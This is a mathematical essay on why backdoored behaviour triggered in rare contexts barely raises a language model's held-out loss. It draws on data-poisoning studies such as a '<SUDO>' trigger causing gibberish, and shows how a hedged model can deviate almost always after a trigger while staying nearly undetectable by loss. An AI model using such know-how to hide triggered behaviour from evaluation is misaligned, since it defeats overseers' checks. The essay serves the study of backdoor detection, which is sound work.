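# Why behaviours confined to rare contexts barely move expected held-out loss

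## Held-out loss as an average over contexts

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Researchers usually evaluate the model by its held-out loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that is similar to its training data but was not included in it. This loss is an average over many positions in many texts, so a model can behave very strangely at a few of them and still have almost the same loss.

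In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 250 doctored documents mixed into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the string `<SUDO>`, then a long run of random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish when the prompt contained that string and coherent text otherwise. Such a behaviour is called a backdoor, and the string that sets it off is the trigger. Someone testing the model without knowing the trigger would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. The team also gave a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a milder backdoor, which switched its output from English to German, and its accuracy on standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

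Those are accuracies on exam-style questions, though, and held-out loss is a more sensitive measure. How far it could move is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which requires a few definitions.

### Log loss on three tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the text a model is given when it predicts the next token. In an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), the context is "The food was", and a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". If the real text continues "delicious but expensive" and each word is one token, the model makes three predictions. The log loss for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

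| Context | Next token in the text | Model's probability for it | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was | delicious | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The food was delicious | but | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| The food was delicious but | expensive | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The losses add up to 4.382 nats, or 1.461 nats per token. Nats are the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the average loss is 2.11 bits per token. Raising e to the average loss in nats gives the perplexity, here 4.31, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about 4.3 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give an equivalent definition of perplexity. They take the probability of the whole text (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125), invert it to get 80, and take the cube root because there are three tokens.

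For a sense of scale, they also compare some very simple models on 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal. A model that predicts each word from the previous one has a perplexity of 170, and one that uses the previous two has a perplexity of 109. That is a large improvement for such models, and it lowers log loss by 0.44 nats per word.

The loss at each step depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In the last row of the table, the model gave 0.10 to "expensive", and the loss would be the same whether the other 0.90 went to sensible alternatives or all of it went to a swear word. The loss also has no upper limit. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity can't be computed in that case.

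### Expected loss and measured loss

Write p for the distribution that the data come from and q for the model. A draw from p gives a context c and the token x that follows it. The expected loss is

L(q) = E[ −ln q(x | c) ], with c and x drawn from p.

Nobody can compute this, since nobody has p. What people do compute is the average of the same quantity over the n positions in some particular test set:

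measured loss = (1/n) × the sum of −ln q(xᵢ | cᵢ) over those n positions.

The test set must stay out of training, or the model will assign it probabilities that are too high. It can be much smaller than the training data. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports losses on a validation set of 6.3 million tokens for models trained on up to 128 billion.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat the loss on each observed word as an estimate of the expected loss at that word, and argue that the averages of the two should agree fairly precisely over a long corpus. That seems right for the overall average, but a rare context that doesn't appear in the test set contributes nothing to the measured loss, even though it has a small weight in the expected loss. From here on, L means the expected loss.

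### Entropy and excess loss

Some of the loss is nobody's fault. A person who has written "The food was" might continue in many ways, and a perfect predictor would still be unsure which. To separate this part out, fix one context c and use the fact that ln(1/q) = ln(1/p) + ln(p/q). The expected loss at c is then

Σ p(x|c) ln(1/q(x|c)) = Σ p(x|c) ln(1/p(x|c)) + Σ p(x|c) ln(p(x|c)/q(x|c)),

where the sums run over all possible next tokens x. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token, and q does not appear in it. The second is the KL divergence from data to model. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives it a concrete reading: if someone compresses text with a code built for q when the text really follows p, the KL divergence is the extra length they pay on average. Now average both sides over contexts:

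L(q) = H + E[ KL( p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c) ) ], with c drawn from p.

KL divergence is never negative, and at a given context it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly. So H is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, and the excess loss δ is whatever lies above it:

δ = L(q) − H = E[ KL( p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c) ) ].

One has to hold fixed how much text the predictor sees. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes the lowest achievable loss depend on context length, which is plainly correct, since a murderer's name is easier to predict from the whole novel than from its last page.

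Test scores don't give δ, the quantity one would like to know. Arora and Goyal use a sentence of Terry Winograd's as an example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and all of it is excess. If a text instead reports the toss of a fair coin, a model that gives heads and tails one half each has the same loss, but none of it is excess. Arora and Goyal conclude that one cannot distinguish the two cases from the corpus alone and has to ask humans.

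More data of the same kind does not obviously help. *Scaling Laws for Code* observes that a context of 4,095 tokens will hardly ever occur twice in a corpus, so the corpus contains only one continuation of it. The paper suggests that the entropy a model faces may therefore approach zero. That holds for the finite corpus treated as a fixed list, but it seems wrong for the distribution the corpus was drawn from. Another programmer could have continued the same file differently, and a single observed continuation can't show whether its probability was 1 or 0.1.

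Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that we can estimate the loss, which is an upper bound on the KL divergence, but we can't estimate the divergence itself without knowing the true probabilities. They allow one exception, when the data come from another model whose probabilities are available.

In practice, researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of models of increasing size and reading off where it levels out. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* fitted two standard formulas to code models and got a floor of 0.2193 from one and about 0.0000008 from the other. Estimates for text can differ less. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tries two values for the floor, an extrapolated 0.593 bits per byte and the 0.638 measured for Kimi-K2-Base, the best model it tested.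 That model's excess loss is about 0.044 bits per byte with the first floor and zero with the second. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits a floor shared by two kinds of model, and states that the shared floor is a structural assumption that its observations don't identify.

Up to sampling error, a measured loss L is an upper bound on H. Since H can't be negative, the excess δ = L − H lies between zero and L. If we evaluate two models on the same distribution, H is the same for both and cancels when we subtract their losses, so L(q₁) − L(q₂) = δ₁ − δ₂. Differences in loss between models are therefore much easier to interpret than the losses themselves.

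### Splitting the average over a rare set

Let A be a set of contexts, for example all those that contain a certain trigger, and let ε be the probability that a context drawn from p lies in A. An average over all contexts is the average outside A and the average on A, each weighted by how often it applies:

L = (1−ε)·L(outside A) + ε·L(on A).

If the loss is 2 nats outside A and 5 nats on A, and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 5 = 2.03 nats. The formula is exact for any A, and the excess loss δ splits the same way because it is also an average over contexts.

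Here p describes ordinary text, in which the trigger is rare and normal text follows it, as when someone quotes the string and continues in plain English. A model that expects gibberish after the trigger would predict that continuation badly. The same model would predict the doctored corpus of Souly and colleagues well, because gibberish follows the trigger there.

The size of ε also depends on what one counts. Losses per token call for a mass per token: the share of token positions whose context lies in A. People often know the share of documents instead. Suppose a share η of documents contain the trigger, each of those has m affected tokens on average, and the average document in the whole corpus is ℓ tokens long. Then N documents hold Nℓ tokens, of which Nηm are affected, and

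ε = η·m/ℓ.

The 250 doctored documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the doctored documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. The trigger could be even rarer in ordinary held-out text. If ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, the corpus would hold 260 million documents, and a little under 0.0001% of them would be doctored. The doctored share of tokens is larger than the share of documents because the doctored documents are longer than the assumed average. The token count slightly overstates the affected text, since each doctored document opens with up to 1,000 characters of normal text before the trigger.

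More often the conversion goes the other way. For the switch to German, the same team put the trigger at a random position in a sample of 2,048 tokens and replaced only the next 300 tokens with a translation. If 1% of samples carried such a trigger, about 0.15% of tokens would be affected. This is ε if A contains only the contexts within 300 tokens after the trigger. If A contains every context with the trigger anywhere in it, an average of half of each triggered sample counts, and ε is 0.5%. Either definition works as long as L(on A) is averaged over the same contexts. A behaviour that changes a single token, such as one wrong digit in a 1,000-token document, has an ε a thousand times smaller than its share of documents.

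Some authors sum the loss over a whole response, while others average it per token. Chen and colleagues use the sum in much of their analysis and note that it generally grows with response length. For such sums, the right weight is η, and the loss on A is the total over an affected document.

### What counts as behaviour

A model's "behaviour" can mean the distribution q(·|c), the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens in a context c, or it can mean the text produced by repeatedly drawing a token from q(·|c) and adding it to the context. The first determines the second. Held-out loss is computed from the probability the model gives to each token of a text that someone else wrote, and the context at each position comes from that text, whatever the model would have written there. It therefore measures neither kind of behaviour directly.

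Held-out loss is easy to confuse with measurements of a model's behaviour, because researchers use perplexity for both. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. They sampled continuations with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the sampled text by more than 50. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who devised the attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, called a reply gibberish if a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it a perplexity above 100. Both papers measured perplexity on the model's output, not on held-out text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) similarly distinguishes a model's loss on real text from the entropy rate (entropy per token) of the text it generates. One would hope that the two are nearly equal for an accurate model,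 but they are measured on different text.

The contexts differ as well. Once a model has written its first few words of nonsense, those words become part of the context for the next word. Such contexts almost never occur under p, so they have almost no weight in held-out loss, even though the model would produce most of the gibberish a user sees in them.

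## How much a change in rare contexts can add to the loss

Suppose someone replaces a model q with another model, q′, that makes the same predictions in every context outside a rare set A. The parts of the expected loss that come from outside A are equal, so they cancel when we subtract:

L(q′) − L(q) = ε · E[ ln( q(x|c) / q′(x|c) ) ], where c is drawn from p restricted to A and x is the token that follows c.

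If the old model q gave the observed token a probability of 0.5 and the new model q′ gives it 0.005, the loss on that token rises by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The expected loss changes by ε times the average of these differences over A. It falls if q′ predicts the rare text better than q did, but because log loss can't go below zero, it can fall by no more than ε times q's average loss on A.

In practice, training a model to behave oddly after a trigger also shifts its predictions elsewhere, because the model uses the same weights in all contexts. The full difference in loss then has a second term, (1−ε) times the average change outside A. This term can easily be larger than the first and can have either sign. But it is a side effect of the training, and a behaviour confined to A doesn't require it.

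### Bounds for accuracy and for log loss

Some measures of error, such as top-1 error, can't exceed 1. Top-1 error is 1 if the model's most likely token differs from the real one and 0 otherwise. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses it as one of its measures of language models. Each model's average top-1 error on A lies between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most 1, and the overall error changes by at most ε. It rises by the full ε only if q was always right on A and q′ is always wrong. If A has a mass of one in ten million, changing a model's behaviour there can change its top-1 error by at most 0.00001 percentage points.

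Log loss needs an extra assumption. Suppose that on A the new model never gives the observed token a probability below some floor f. Its loss at each position is then at most ln(1/f), while the old model's loss was at least zero, so

L(q′) − L(q) ≤ ε · ln(1/f).

Subtracting q's own loss on A from ln(1/f) tightens the bound slightly, but the logarithm's slow growth matters more. A model that assigns the right token a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats on that token, and at one in a trillion the loss only doubles. Making the behaviour on A more extreme therefore has little effect on the bound, whereas making A ten times more common raises it tenfold.

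### One document in a million

Suppose a trigger occurs in one document of a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, each 1,000 tokens long. After the trigger, the new model assigns high probability to something other than the ordinary text that follows, so its loss on each of the next 100 tokens is 10 nats higher than the old model's. This is a severe failure, because 10 extra nats means that the new model gives each real token about 1/22,000 of the probability the old model gave it. For comparison, a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a total loss of only 10.8 nats per token.

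The 100 affected tokens add 10 nats each, so the total loss on that document rises by 1,000 nats. Averaged over the corpus's billion tokens, this is an increase of 0.000001 nats per token. The formula gives the same result. The fraction of tokens affected is ε = 0.000001 × 100/1,000, or one in ten million, and multiplying it by 10 nats gives 0.000001 nats per token.

A change in loss multiplies perplexity by e raised to that change. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives about 2 nats per token as a typical loss for a language model. A loss of exactly 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.389056, which the trigger raises to 7.389063. The gap of 0.44 nats between Jurafsky and Martin's two simple models is about 440,000 times the trigger's effect on the loss.

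If the rare contexts have a total probability of one in ten million, the behaviour would have to add an average of 100,000 nats to the loss on the affected tokens to raise the overall loss by even 0.01 nats per token. The model would have to give the real tokens probabilities of around e^−100,000, which has more than 43,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

### Zero probabilities

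The exception is when q′ gives zero or extremely low probability to tokens that can occur after contexts in A. If the probability is zero, the expected loss is infinite for any ε above zero, because any positive weight times infinity is infinite. Extremely small probabilities can also add a lot to the loss. At ε = 0.0000001, a model could add one nat per token to its expected loss by giving each real token in A a probability of e^−10,000,000.

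*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes how older n-gram models handled words never seen after a given phrase. An n-gram model estimates probabilities by counting how often each word follows a phrase, and nearly all possible combinations have a count of zero. Its builders therefore smoothed it by moving some probability to the unseen words.

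Common methods of generating text deliberately set some probabilities to zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, then drops the rest. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with that threshold allows no other word. The truncated distribution would therefore have infinite loss on a text that continues "My name was". Researchers normally compute held-out loss from the probabilities before truncation, so truncation doesn't affect the loss they report.

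### Why language models have a floor

Before truncation, a language model gives every token some probability. Its last step computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

q(x) = e^(score of x) / (sum of e^(score of y) over all tokens y).

An exponential is always positive, so no finite score can produce a probability of zero. To get an actual floor, suppose that all scores lie between −B and B and that the vocabulary has V tokens. The numerator is at least e^−B. The denominator is a sum of V terms, none larger than e^B. Hence

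q(x) ≥ 1 / (V · e^(2B)), and the log loss is at most ln V + 2B.

The scores are bounded because the model computes them from a vector and a matrix that are both bounded. In the architecture described in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), a normalisation step keeps the length of the network's final vector at or below 1. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per token to get the scores, so the absolute value of a score can't exceed the length of its row (divided by the sampling temperature). The paper assumes that the matrix is bounded, and any particular trained model satisfies this assumption because its weights are finite.

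The resulting bound may still be too large to be useful. Lotfi and colleagues consider bounding a language model's worst-case loss directly. They note that this loss must be finite because there are only finitely many possible inputs, but that the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large for their purposes. Normalising the final vector seems to remove this dependence on depth, because the vector's length stays within the same limit however many layers come before it, but the bound still depends on the size of the matrix.

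Google's Gemma 2 models have a much more definite limit. They replace each final score o with 30 · tanh(o/30), which always lies between −30 and 30 (*Gemma 2* technical report, 2024). The vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so the log loss on any token is at most ln 256,000 + 60, or about 72.5 nats, and the token's probability is at least roughly 3 × 10^−32. A loss that high would require every wrong token to have the highest possible score. If the model is certain of one wrong token, scoring it 30 and every other token −30, the loss is 60 nats.

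The cap is a separate last step, so *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) could remove it from Gemma 2 without changing the weights, and only the final scores differed. Google's later models may well have kept the cap, since a configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists the same value of 30 for a model with the Gemma 4 architecture.

With a floor like Gemma 2's, the trigger appearing in one document out of a million can add at most 0.0000072 nats per token, even if the model does as badly as possible on all 100 affected tokens. That is about seven times the figure in the example. Raising the expected loss by 0.01 nats per token would take a rare set with a mass of at least 0.00014, or about one token in 7,200.

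One can also put a floor under any model from outside. Lotfi and colleagues do so because their guarantees about held-out loss depend on the range of values the loss can take. At every token, they mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess:

smoothed probability = (1−α) × model's probability + α/V.

With this mixture, no token has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). Finzi and colleagues choose α by a formula, and their illustrative values of V = 50,000 and a complexity term of 1/9 give α ≈ 0.1 and a maximum loss of 13.1 nats. The mixture also multiplies the model's own predicted probabilities by 0.9, which adds at most 0.105 nats per token. That is large compared with the effect of a rare trigger, but a smaller α adds less and still gives a finite maximum. With α = 0.001, the maximum is 17.7 nats and the mixture adds at most 0.001 nats per token. *Sparse Semantic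 Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also uses this mixture to bound the loss.

### A hedge over the whole continuation

A floor on each token's probability limits the loss per token, but the loss on a whole document can still be very large. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) constructs a model that gives every token at least some minimum probability at every step, and gives exactly that minimum to each token of the correct answer. The probability of a correct answer of T tokens is then the minimum raised to the power T. With Gemma 2's floor, 100 such tokens would add 7,245 nats to the loss. Chen and colleagues' coverage profile measures how often a model gives a whole response far less probability than it has under the data distribution.

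A long deviation need not add much to the loss, even when ordinary text follows the trigger. A model can deviate almost every time it writes after the trigger, yet this can add only a few nats to its total loss on an ordinary document of any length.

To see how, let P be the normal model and D a deviating one, and write P(x) and D(x) for the probabilities that they give to an entire continuation x after the trigger. Define a third model by mixing the two:

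Q(x) = λ·P(x) + (1−λ)·D(x).

The weight λ is the hedge. Since D(x) can't be negative, Q(x) is at least λ·P(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln Q(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/λ).

So Q's total loss on the continuation exceeds the normal model's by at most ln(1/λ) nats. With λ = 0.01, this limit is 4.6 nats for the whole document, however long the continuation is.

This is a standard result about prediction. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) proves it for a mixture of any number of predictors. On any sequence, whatever its source, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of its best member by between zero and ln(1/w), where w is the best member's initial weight. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the same inequality for mixtures that include at least one good model. The mixture can have a lower loss than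 the normal model on a text that the deviating model predicts better.

After the trigger, 99% of Q's continuations come from the deviating model, D. This is because sampling from Q is equivalent to choosing D with probability 0.99 or P with probability 0.01 before the first token, then sampling the whole continuation from the chosen model.

A model that starts out heavily weighted towards gibberish can still predict ordinary text well, because it updates its predictions after each token. Suppose the normal model gives each token of an ordinary text a probability of 0.5, while the deviating model, which predicts gibberish, gives each of them 0.001. After every token, the weights on the two models shift by Bayes' rule towards whichever predicted it better.

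| Token after the trigger | Weight on normal model beforehand | Mixture's probability for the token | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0060 | 4.4245 |
| 2 | 0.8347 | 0.4175 | 0.1803 |
| 3 | 0.9996 | 0.4998 | 0.0004 |

A single ordinary word raises the weight on the normal model from 1% to 83%, and a second raises it to 99.96%. Almost all of the extra loss falls on the first word. If w is the current weight on the normal model, Bayes' rule gives w = λ·P/Q for the text so far, so the extra loss so far is ln(w/λ). Because w cannot exceed 1, the total never exceeds ln(1/λ).

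If the model in the million-document example had been hedged like this, the trigger would have cost it at most 4.6 nats where the unhedged model lost 1,000. The average over the corpus rises by 0.0000000046 nats per token. In the notation for documents, with η the share of documents that contain the trigger and ℓ the average document length,

L(Q) − L(P) ≤ (η/ℓ) · ln(1/λ).

The bound no longer depends on the number of tokens over which the model deviates. Consider the unrealistic case where every document in the corpus contains the trigger once. The hedged model would write gibberish after the trigger 99% of the time, but its expected loss would be at most 0.0046 nats per token above normal. So a small increase in loss isn't always due to the low weight of the rare set.

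A smaller hedge doesn't add much more loss, either. With λ equal to one in a million, the added loss is at most 13.8 nats per triggered document, and practically every sampled continuation deviates. For the bound to reach the full 1,000 nats, λ would have to be e^−1,000.

If a document contains several triggers and each one resets the weights, each can add ln(1/λ) to the loss. The hedge also does little to reduce the loss when the deviation is only one token long, such as a single wrong digit, because there are no later tokens on which the model could return to normal. To implement the hedge, a real network would need to notice, from the words since the trigger, that the text is ordinary, and then stop expecting gibberish. This is plausible, because language models are generally good at picking up from context what kind of text they are reading, but the inequality shows only that such a model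 is possible. The doctored documents of Souly and colleagues, for instance, gave the model no reason to keep any particular weight on normal text after the trigger, so one would have to measure how much weight a trained model keeps.

### A hedge at every token

The result depends on the mixture being over whole continuations. Suppose the model instead mixes the two predictions at every token, with fixed weights of 0.01 on the normal one and 0.99 on the deviating one, however much ordinary text it has seen. Koolen and de Rooij call this an elementwise mixture and observe that no learning occurs, because the mixture doesn't track how well its members have predicted. Their bound on its extra loss grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the normal model is the best choice throughout, the bound is ln(1/λ) per token, where λ is the normal model's weight (here 0.01).

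With the same probabilities as in the table, every token adds 4.42 nats to the loss, as the first does. The total over 100 tokens is 442 nats, compared with 4.6 for the mixture over whole continuations. The model also writes different text. Each token comes from the deviating prediction with probability 0.99, so only about 37% of 100-token continuations would come entirely from that prediction.

Such stray tokens can have large effects. Hewitt and colleagues smoothed a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, with a uniform distribution. The model produced coherent text until it sampled a word with a count of zero in that context, then produced nonsense because the resulting phrase wasn't in its training data. The researchers suggest thinking of neural language models as the true distribution plus a little nearly uniform smoothing at each token. If that is roughly right,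 it explains why these models avoid infinite loss. But such smoothing wouldn't give a deviating model the low-loss hedge described above, because it falls back on a nearly random guess, which is much worse than the normal prediction.

Lotfi and colleagues found mixing at every token more effective for their bounds than mixing over whole documents, probably because their fallback is a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of 50,000, uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so falling back on it for a whole document would rarely help. Mixing at every token limits the loss from one very bad prediction while still using the model's predictions for the other tokens. Falling back for a whole document adds little loss only when the fallback predicts that document well.

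### Many rare contexts together

If a model deviates on many rare sets of contexts instead of one, and the sets don't overlap, the total change in loss is the sum of each set's mass (ε₁, ε₂ and so on) times the average extra loss on that set. With many sets, the total may not be negligible even if each term is.

Suppose the unhedged model had a million triggers, one for each document in the million-document corpus. Each would add 0.000001 nats per token, as before, and together they would add one nat, raising the perplexity from 7.4 to 20.1. That increase would be obvious, even though each trigger is as rare as the original one.

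*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best-known analysis of how rare cases add up. Feldman wanted to explain why image and text classifiers do well when they memorise their training examples, including odd ones. In his model, the data consist of many subpopulations, some common and a long tail of rare ones. In pictures of birds, for example, a subpopulation might be a particular species seen from a particular angle. A learner can't reliably predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it.

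His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. The frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples then come from a subpopulation that appears only once. Failing to fit one of these examples adds about 0.47/50,000, or 0.0009 percentage points, to a learner's expected error. There are about 8,500 of them, and 8,500 × 0.47/50,000 is 8%. A learner that guesses at random among ten classes is still right a tenth of the time, which leaves an excess error of about 7%. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, so ignoring these examples raises the error by about half. With only two classes, the excess is 4% and the best possible error is 8.5%.

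Feldman measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, so each subpopulation can contribute no more than its own frequency to the total error. The bound of ε holds for each subpopulation, but the sum of their contributions is still large.

The size of the sum depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. For example, if a million kinds of context are ranked from most to least common, their frequencies could be proportional to 1/rank, as in Zipf's law, or fall more steeply, in proportion to 1/rank².

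| Frequency proportional to | Total mass of ranks above 1,000 | Total mass of ranks above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 48% | 16% |
| 1/rank² | 0.061% | 0.00055% |

Under Zipf's law, the 900,000 contexts ranked beyond 100,000th each have a frequency below one in a million, but together they make up 16% of the data. If a model's loss rose by 10 nats on just one of them, its expected loss would rise by less than 0.00001 nats, while the same increase on all of them would add 1.6 nats. Under the steeper law, that increase on all 900,000 would add about 0.00005 nats.

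Whether a given dataset has a heavy tail is therefore an empirical question. Feldman cites evidence that the categories in image and text datasets often follow Zipf-like laws. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says his theory assumes that rare subpopulations make up a significant share of the data, for example 5–10%. It cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. If the loss on a 5–10% share rose by 10 nats, the expected loss would rise by 0.5 to 1 nat, which is still very large.

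Each context can be arbitrarily rare while the rare contexts together keep the same share of the probability mass. Feldman gives an example in which half of the mass belongs to points with frequency 1/n and the other half to points with frequency 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. With n = 50,000, the rarer half consists of 1.25 billion points, each with a frequency of one in 2.5 billion. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) has a similar example with 2^n subpopulations, where the rarer ones again hold about half of the mass. A model that was wrong on all of Feldman's rarest points would be wrong half the time, even though a learner gains almost nothing by memorising any one of them, because it will probably never see that point again.

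The loss stays low because the contexts in which the model changes have a small total probability, added up over all of its triggers. It is not enough for each context to be rare, since long contexts hardly ever repeat and almost any one of them is extremely rare by itself. A model that deviated in every context it had never seen before would deviate nearly everywhere, and ε would be close to 1. If training on one trigger also made the model respond to similar strings, those would count towards ε as well.

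## What a small excess loss implies about behaviour in rare contexts

Changing a model's predictions on a rare set A usually adds little to its loss. The reverse question is how much a low loss reveals about the model's predictions on A. Suppose the model's excess loss is δ, and write K for its average KL divergence from the data in contexts drawn from A. Splitting the excess loss over A and the remaining contexts gives

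δ = ε·K + (1−ε)·(average KL outside A) ≥ ε·K,

and therefore K ≤ δ/ε.

The proof works because KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the term for contexts outside A can only lower the total. To see why it's never negative, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. At any one context,

KL = −Σ p·ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p·(q/p − 1) = 1 − Σ q ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the tokens that can occur under p. In other words, no model predicts better on average than the true probabilities do, in any context, so good predictions elsewhere can't compensate for bad ones on A. The argument also needs δ to be an excess over the true distribution, as in the identity that *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves as a theorem. It fails for the gap between two imperfect models, because that gap can be negative in some contexts.

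The bound is useless when ε is much smaller than δ. If δ is 0.01 nats per token and a trigger affects one token in ten million, the bound allows an average KL of 100,000 nats on A. Gemma 2's cap on its logits already gives a much tighter bound.

An excess of 0.01 nats is probably also optimistic. Measured against the extrapolated floor mentioned earlier, Kimi-K2-Base's excess loss is 0.044 bits per byte, or about 0.12 nats per token at four bytes per token. Without an estimate of the floor, we know only that δ is at most the loss itself. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, the bound is then 2/ε, which is weak even if A contains every context.

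The inequality is more useful when applied to many contexts together. Contexts where the KL is at least t contribute at least t times their total mass to the excess loss δ, so that mass can't exceed δ/t. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of the probability mass belongs to contexts with a KL of 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% to contexts with 10 nats or more. A low excess loss therefore guarantees good predictions in most contexts, by probability, but it doesn't identify the exceptions.

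### From KL divergence to probabilities of events

A KL divergence of 1 nat is hard to interpret as behaviour. Total variation distance (TV) is easier, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If an English word comes next 99% of the time in some context, and the TV between data and model there is 0.05, the model gives English words a probability of at least 94%.

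Pinsker's inequality converts one measure into the other:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. Take any event, such as "the next token is an English word", and let its probability be a under the data and b under the model. Sorting tokens into those that belong to the event and those that don't discards information, which can't increase the KL divergence. The full divergence is therefore at least the divergence between the two-outcome distributions, and

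KL ≥ ∫ from b to a of (a−x)/(x(1−x)) dx ≥ 4 · ∫ from b to a of (a−x) dx = 2(a−b)².

The second step uses the fact that x(1−x) is at most 1/4. The result holds for every event, including the one where a and b differ most, and that difference is the total variation distance (TV).

TV can't exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL passes 2 nats. Canonne recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

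TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)),

which stays below 1 for any finite KL. Its proof is also short. The larger of p and q, summed over all tokens, comes to 1 + TV, and the smaller comes to 1 − TV. The product of these sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is at least (Σ√(pq))². Jensen's inequality then gives Σ√(pq) ≥ e^(−KL/2), and squaring this yields 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL).

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a KL of about 1.594 nats and looser above that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). Both bounds are concave in the KL, so inserting the average KL on A into either one bounds the average TV there. For δ = 0.01 nats per token, the results are as follows.

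| Mass of A (ε) | Average KL on A, at most | TV by Pinsker, at most | TV by Bretagnolle–Huber, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all contexts) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 10 | no information | 0.99998 |

The loss still restricts the model's behaviour on A quite a lot if A makes up a tenth of the data, but hardly at all if A is one token in a thousand. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an average TV below one half on A only if ε is more than 2δ, which here is 2% of all tokens. With Kimi-K2-Base's estimated excess of 0.12 nats, A would have to contain about a quarter of all tokens for the same guarantee.

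### A model whose excess loss all comes from A

One might hope that a cleverer proof would give a better bound than δ/ε. It can't, because some models reach it exactly.

Let the model match the data perfectly outside A. In every context in A, pick a token g that never occurs there in the data, and set

q(x|c) = λ·p(x|c) for every ordinary token x, and q(g|c) = 1 − λ.

Each ordinary token has λ times its true probability, so the KL in that context is ln(1/λ). If λ = e^(−δ/ε), the KL is δ/ε and the model's total excess loss is ε · δ/ε = δ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, λ is about 0.000045. The model outputs the wrong token 99.995% of the time in every context in A, but its excess loss over all the data is only 0.01 nats per token.

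This construction is also the worst case for any behaviour that never occurs in the data. Suppose the model produces such a behaviour with probability b. Sorting outcomes into "behaviour" and "no behaviour" gives probabilities of 0 and 1 under the data, against b and 1−b under the model. The KL is therefore at least ln(1/(1−b)), so

b ≤ 1 − e^(−KL).

For the three rare sets in the table, this limits the average probability of the behaviour to 9.5%, 63% and 99.995%, and the constructed model reaches all three limits. They are a little lower than the limits from Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber, because those also cover behaviours that occur in the data but at a different rate.

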